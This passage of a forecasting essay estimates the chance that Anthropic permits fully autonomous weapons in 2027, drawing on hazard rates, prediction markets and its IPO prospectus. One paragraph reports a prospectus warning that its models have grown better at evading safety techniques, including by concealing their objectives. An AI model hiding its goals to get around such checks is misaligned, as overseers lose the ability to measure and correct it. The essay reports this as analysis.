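| A war that most Americans see as defensive | 10% | × 3 | 1.20 | 7.5% |
| Anthropic gets a new chief executive | 5% | × 3 | 1.10 | 7.8% |
| The Pentagon gets a new secretary | 20% | × 0.5 | 0.90 | 8.6% |
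| Anthropic's shares trade publicly | Has happened | × 1.2 | 1.20 | 7.5% |
| A rival openly supplies a fully autonomous weapon | 30% | × 1.5 | 1.15 | 7.6% |
| All of them | | | 0.66 | 10.7% |

Together the factors lower the monthly rate from 1.1% to 0.7%, which gives about an 8% chance that Anthropic publicly permits fully autonomous weapons in 2027. The table includes decimals only to show which way the forecast moves.

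The first factor has the most effect. The base rate treats the nine months since the ultimatum like any other nine months, though Anthropic's leaders spent them refusing a customer that was punishing them for it. In its statement before the deadline, Anthropic also wrote that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Both suggest that its leaders will accept losses to keep a position. But Amodei thinks such weapons may become acceptable once they are reliable, and Shoker thinks this could leave Anthropic supporting weapons with less human supervision than current American policy requires. The factor would be much lower than 0.5 for a company that objected on principle.

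A court victory would remove one reason for Anthropic to give in. Morse expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, but Anthropic would still have to win, and the ruling would have to come in 2027. The estimate is therefore 40%.

Most wars do not change the forecast, because the operations in Venezuela and Iran did not change Anthropic's limits. Only an attack that Americans see as a threat to themselves or a close ally seems likely to shift American opinion as Russia's invasion of Ukraine shifted European opinion.

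No new president takes office before January 2029, so in 2027 a change on the government's side would most likely mean a new defense secretary. A successor might settle without demanding that Anthropic drop its limits, which Hegseth seems unlikely to do. In June he posted that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out "forever", and his department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

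The factor for rivals is small because most of them have already changed their stance. If the eight companies on the Pentagon's May list had been enough to reach Anthropic's threshold, Anthropic probably would have changed its own stance by now.

The choice of base rate affects the forecast more than most of the adjustments do. With the original rate of 3.0% a month, the same factors give 21%. The statistical uncertainty is also large because the data include only two changes. Applying the same factors to a 95% confidence interval for the base rate gives forecasts from 1% to 27%, even if every assumption in the table is right.

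Estimates for the other two questions are rougher. Companies have often loosened a contract without changing their rules, so the chance of a contract that leaves out the limit may be a little higher, say 10%. If only a third of such contracts became public in time, a question that defaulted to No would resolve Yes about 3% of the time. The forecast would then depend mostly on whether the contract stayed secret, so the contract question above is void if nobody sees the text.

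A practice forecast can start with whether such weapons exist. Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus (2025), a site where people predict without betting money, estimated when a G-20 country will first field them. Their median was May 2031, with a 25% chance by late April 2029, or about 7.5% in any one year. Multiplying that by the 8% chance that Anthropic publicly permits Claude's use in them gives 0.6%. This doesn't account for whether the builders would choose Claude or whether anyone would confirm it.

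### What Anthropic's prospectus tells investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

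Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers might delay purchases, decline to buy or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The company also says its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

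Such warnings are weak evidence of what will happen. Risk factors fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, and companies list every danger they can think of because shareholders may sue over one they left out. Investors evidently did not think the dispute would ruin Anthropic. The company can afford to keep refusing, because it had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) and its lost Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year.

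The prospectus is more useful on who could change the company's position. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover pages that a company owned by the seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares or complain, but they can't outvote the founders. The factor of 1.2 for the listing is therefore modest, allowing for analysts and large funds that would like to see the government as a customer again.

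The trust would matter more if the founders left. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and the trust to take over once enough of them have gone. He thinks the trustees are a good governance body but not an AI safety one. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) notes that one of the four trustees runs a leading national security think tank. That doesn't mean the trustee supports autonomous weapons, and many people in national security backed Anthropic in court. But the limits seem to depend on a few people's convictions, so the table triples the rate for a new chief executive.

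According to Nolan, Anthropic also gave investors a warning that bears on Amodei's reliability test. It said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions "may decline as a result". Overton (2026), in *Anthropic’s prospectus*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that the company's disclosures show how limited AI safeguards and human oversight are, with troubling implications for war. After this warning, Anthropic would find it awkward to announce the next year that Claude can safely choose targets on its own.

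### What the method would have said in 2018 and 2024

In June 2018 Google had just published its pledge against weapons, and no AI company had ever dropped such a rule. A record with no changes implies a rate of zero, which is implausible, so statisticians often add one imaginary change. The longest comparable record was that of the Science Council of Japan, which had kept its pledge for 68 years, or 816 months. Adding one change gives a rate of 0.12% a month. A forecast at that rate would have given Google a 1.5% chance of dropping its pledge within a year, and it would have looked right every year until 2025. The forecast for the whole period to February 2025, when Google did drop the pledge, would have been about 9%.

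In July 2018, Anthony (2018) asked Metaculus users how many of the top 10 AI companies would pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected 6.23, but the answer in November was two. They may have assumed that the movement of that spring would continue.

A hazard rate would have given a better forecast. Suppose that one company in ten, Google, had adopted such a pledge in the previous year. That rate, one change in 120 institution-months, implies 0.3 further pledges over the four months until the question resolved, for a total of 1.3. Starting the count in March 2018, when Maven became public, gives a total of 2.2, which is almost exactly right. Both totals are much closer than the crowd's, though the accuracy of the second is partly luck, because a forecaster at the time had no good reason to prefer one starting date to the other.

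The method fails worst when applied to January 2024. By then the four AI companies had gone a combined total of about 106 months without a change. Adding one imaginary change gives a rate of 0.9% a month, or a 12% chance that any particular company would loosen its rules by early February 2025. The expected number of companies loosening their rules was therefore about 0.5, but all four did. If their decisions were independent, the chance of that at 12% each was about 1 in 5,000.

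Adjusting the rates would have helped, but not enough. By the end of 2023, OpenAI's work with DARPA and the Pentagon's interest in AI were both public. A forecaster who responded by multiplying every company's rate by five would have put each company's chance of changing at 47%, and the chance that all four would change at only 5%.

The failure came mostly from treating the companies as independent, although they shared a customer and a political climate. It may be more accurate to count the four changes as one wave. One wave in the 102 months from June 2018 to December 2026 is about 1% a month, or an 11% chance of another in 2027. That is close to the 12% base rate above, but it implies that in most years no company changes its stance, while in a few years nearly all of them do. Anthropic might not join even if there is another wave, since it stayed out in 2026 when others signed the Pentagon's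 terms.

### How the prediction markets did

Traders on prediction markets were calm about Anthropic in early March 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column reported that the chance of a valuation above $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76% after the Pentagon's announcement, then recovered to 83%. Traders put the chance that the designation would stick at 28%. The column's explanation was that the law covered only work done for the Pentagon, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had too much invested in Anthropic to let Hegseth go further.

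The markets were right about the money, though even the optimistic forecasts were too low. They were less accurate about the courts, where the designation under the 2018 law survived its first full review and was still in force in early December.

Traders also overestimated the chance of a quick settlement between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The question on a deal by April 30 resolved No. In mid-May, Polymarket traders put the chance of a deal at 14% by the end of that month and 25% by the end of June. The price tracker Orrery showed the June price at 23 cents on May 18, which implies a chance of about 17% a month. The two sides announced no deal by either date.

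| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges among ten AI companies, July 2018 | 6.23 | 2 |
| Anthropic worth over $500 billion in 2026 | 90%, then 76%, then 83% | Yes, over $2 trillion in November |
| The designation sticks, early March 2026 | 28% | One struck down, one upheld so far |
| Anthropic accepts "all lawful use" by July 1, 2026 | 12% on March 25 | It did not |
| Deal with the Pentagon by May 31 | 14% in mid-May | None announced |
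| Deal with the Pentagon by June 30 | 25% in mid-May | None announced |
| Google keeps Anthropic's limits through 2026 | 54% in May | Open; Google signed without binding limits, according to Turner |

The 12% comes from *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026), a question on Manifold, where people bet play money. It is the only forecast in the table about whether Anthropic would give up its limits, and it covered about three months when the pressure was highest. Spread evenly, that is roughly 4% a month, several times the 0.7% above. Anthropic's refusal since then is a reason to go lower, but the gap also shows how much the forecast depends on who is asked and when.

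Play-money prices can be misleading. On the same day, three weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Manifold users put the probability that it had done so at only 97%. Few people bother to correct the last few percentage points, so a listed chance of 3% may mean almost no chance. The Google question, Manifold's *Will Google stick to the same red lines as Anthropic*, attracted 19 traders and was still at 54% in May, though news of Google's contract had come out in late April. The traders may have missed the news, or may have expected that nobody could prove what the contract allowed.

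### Early signs

Several of the past shifts left traces before anyone announced them, and similar traces would be a reason to raise or lower the 8%.

- Work that goes further than the published rule. OpenAI was helping with the DARPA contest before it rewrote its policy, and arms contractors were building on Llama before Meta announced its exception. A weapons trial that includes Claude would be the most important sign of this kind.
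- A formal review. Institutions that opened one usually decided within about six months, so news that Anthropic's board, or an outside panel, is reconsidering the limits would matter more than an interview.
- Reliability tests. If Anthropic published results on target selection, or set up joint tests with the Pentagon, it would be preparing to say that Claude now meets Amodei's condition.
- Departures. American listed companies must report within four business days that a chief executive is leaving, so the public would learn of it quickly.
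- The wording of later securities filings. Anthropic will now publish annual and quarterly reports, and a reader can compare each description of the dispute with the last one. A new Pentagon contract might not appear in them, because $100 million a year is too small to matter to a company of this size.
- A revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. If officials loosened it, the limit in OpenAI's contract would loosen too, without a new contract or an announcement.

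### The case for a swing back

Almost all the evidence behind the 8% rate comes from years when companies were loosening their rules. The rate measures how often restrictions end, so a forecaster who relies on it alone will never predict a new one. In 1966, a forecaster working from the previous twenty years would have expected universities to keep accepting military research, but by 1970 MIT and Stanford were giving up laboratories that did it.

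Companies do tighten their limits. Google left Maven in 2018, Microsoft cut off an Israeli surveillance unit in 2025, and OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement in 2026. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have each faced this kind of pressure for about 105 months, and OpenAI for about 35. That is three concessions in 350 institution-months, or 0.9% a month. At that rate, there is about a 56% chance that at least one of the eight companies on the Pentagon's May list will make a public concession in 2027. The estimate is rough. The three cases came to attention because the companies gave way, and some of the eight are much less exposed to protest than Google was. Still, a concession somewhere in the industry looks considerably more likely than Anthropic permitting autonomous weapons.

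Refusing the Pentagon also helped Anthropic's business, at least at first. Astral Codex Ten noted that Claude rose from 120th place in Apple's App Store in January to first after the standoff, and quoted people who said they were moving their companies to it. If rivals conclude that limits attract customers, they might ask for limits of their own. Polls also show that more Americans support than oppose a company's right to restrict such uses.

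A disaster could change companies' stance faster than a marketing advantage could. On Metaculus, 59 forecasters gave an 80% chance that "slaughterbots" will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. Most of the restrictions so far have followed scandals, but institutions have also often refused to change after a scandal, as Dow did when it renewed its napalm contract. A disaster would therefore make companies reconsider their stance but might not change it. An international ban looks unlikely, as forecasters on the same site gave a 5% chance that the United States will sign a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons before 2031.

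The strongest argument against a swing away from military work is that leaving has become harder. Signed agreements now include the "any lawful use" term, staff and secure servers are in place, and the Pentagon has shown that it may punish a supplier who objects. A company under pressure would therefore probably end one disputed use and keep the military as a customer, as Stanford and Microsoft did.

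The January 2026 order that requires the term is easier to undo, because a defense secretary issued it and a successor could quickly withdraw it. Suppliers that accepted the term only because they had to could then ask for limits again. Others might not want limits, since Hegseth said that no other vendor had ever raised the concerns Anthropic did. The first contracts signed after a withdrawal would show which companies had sincerely supported Anthropic's limits.
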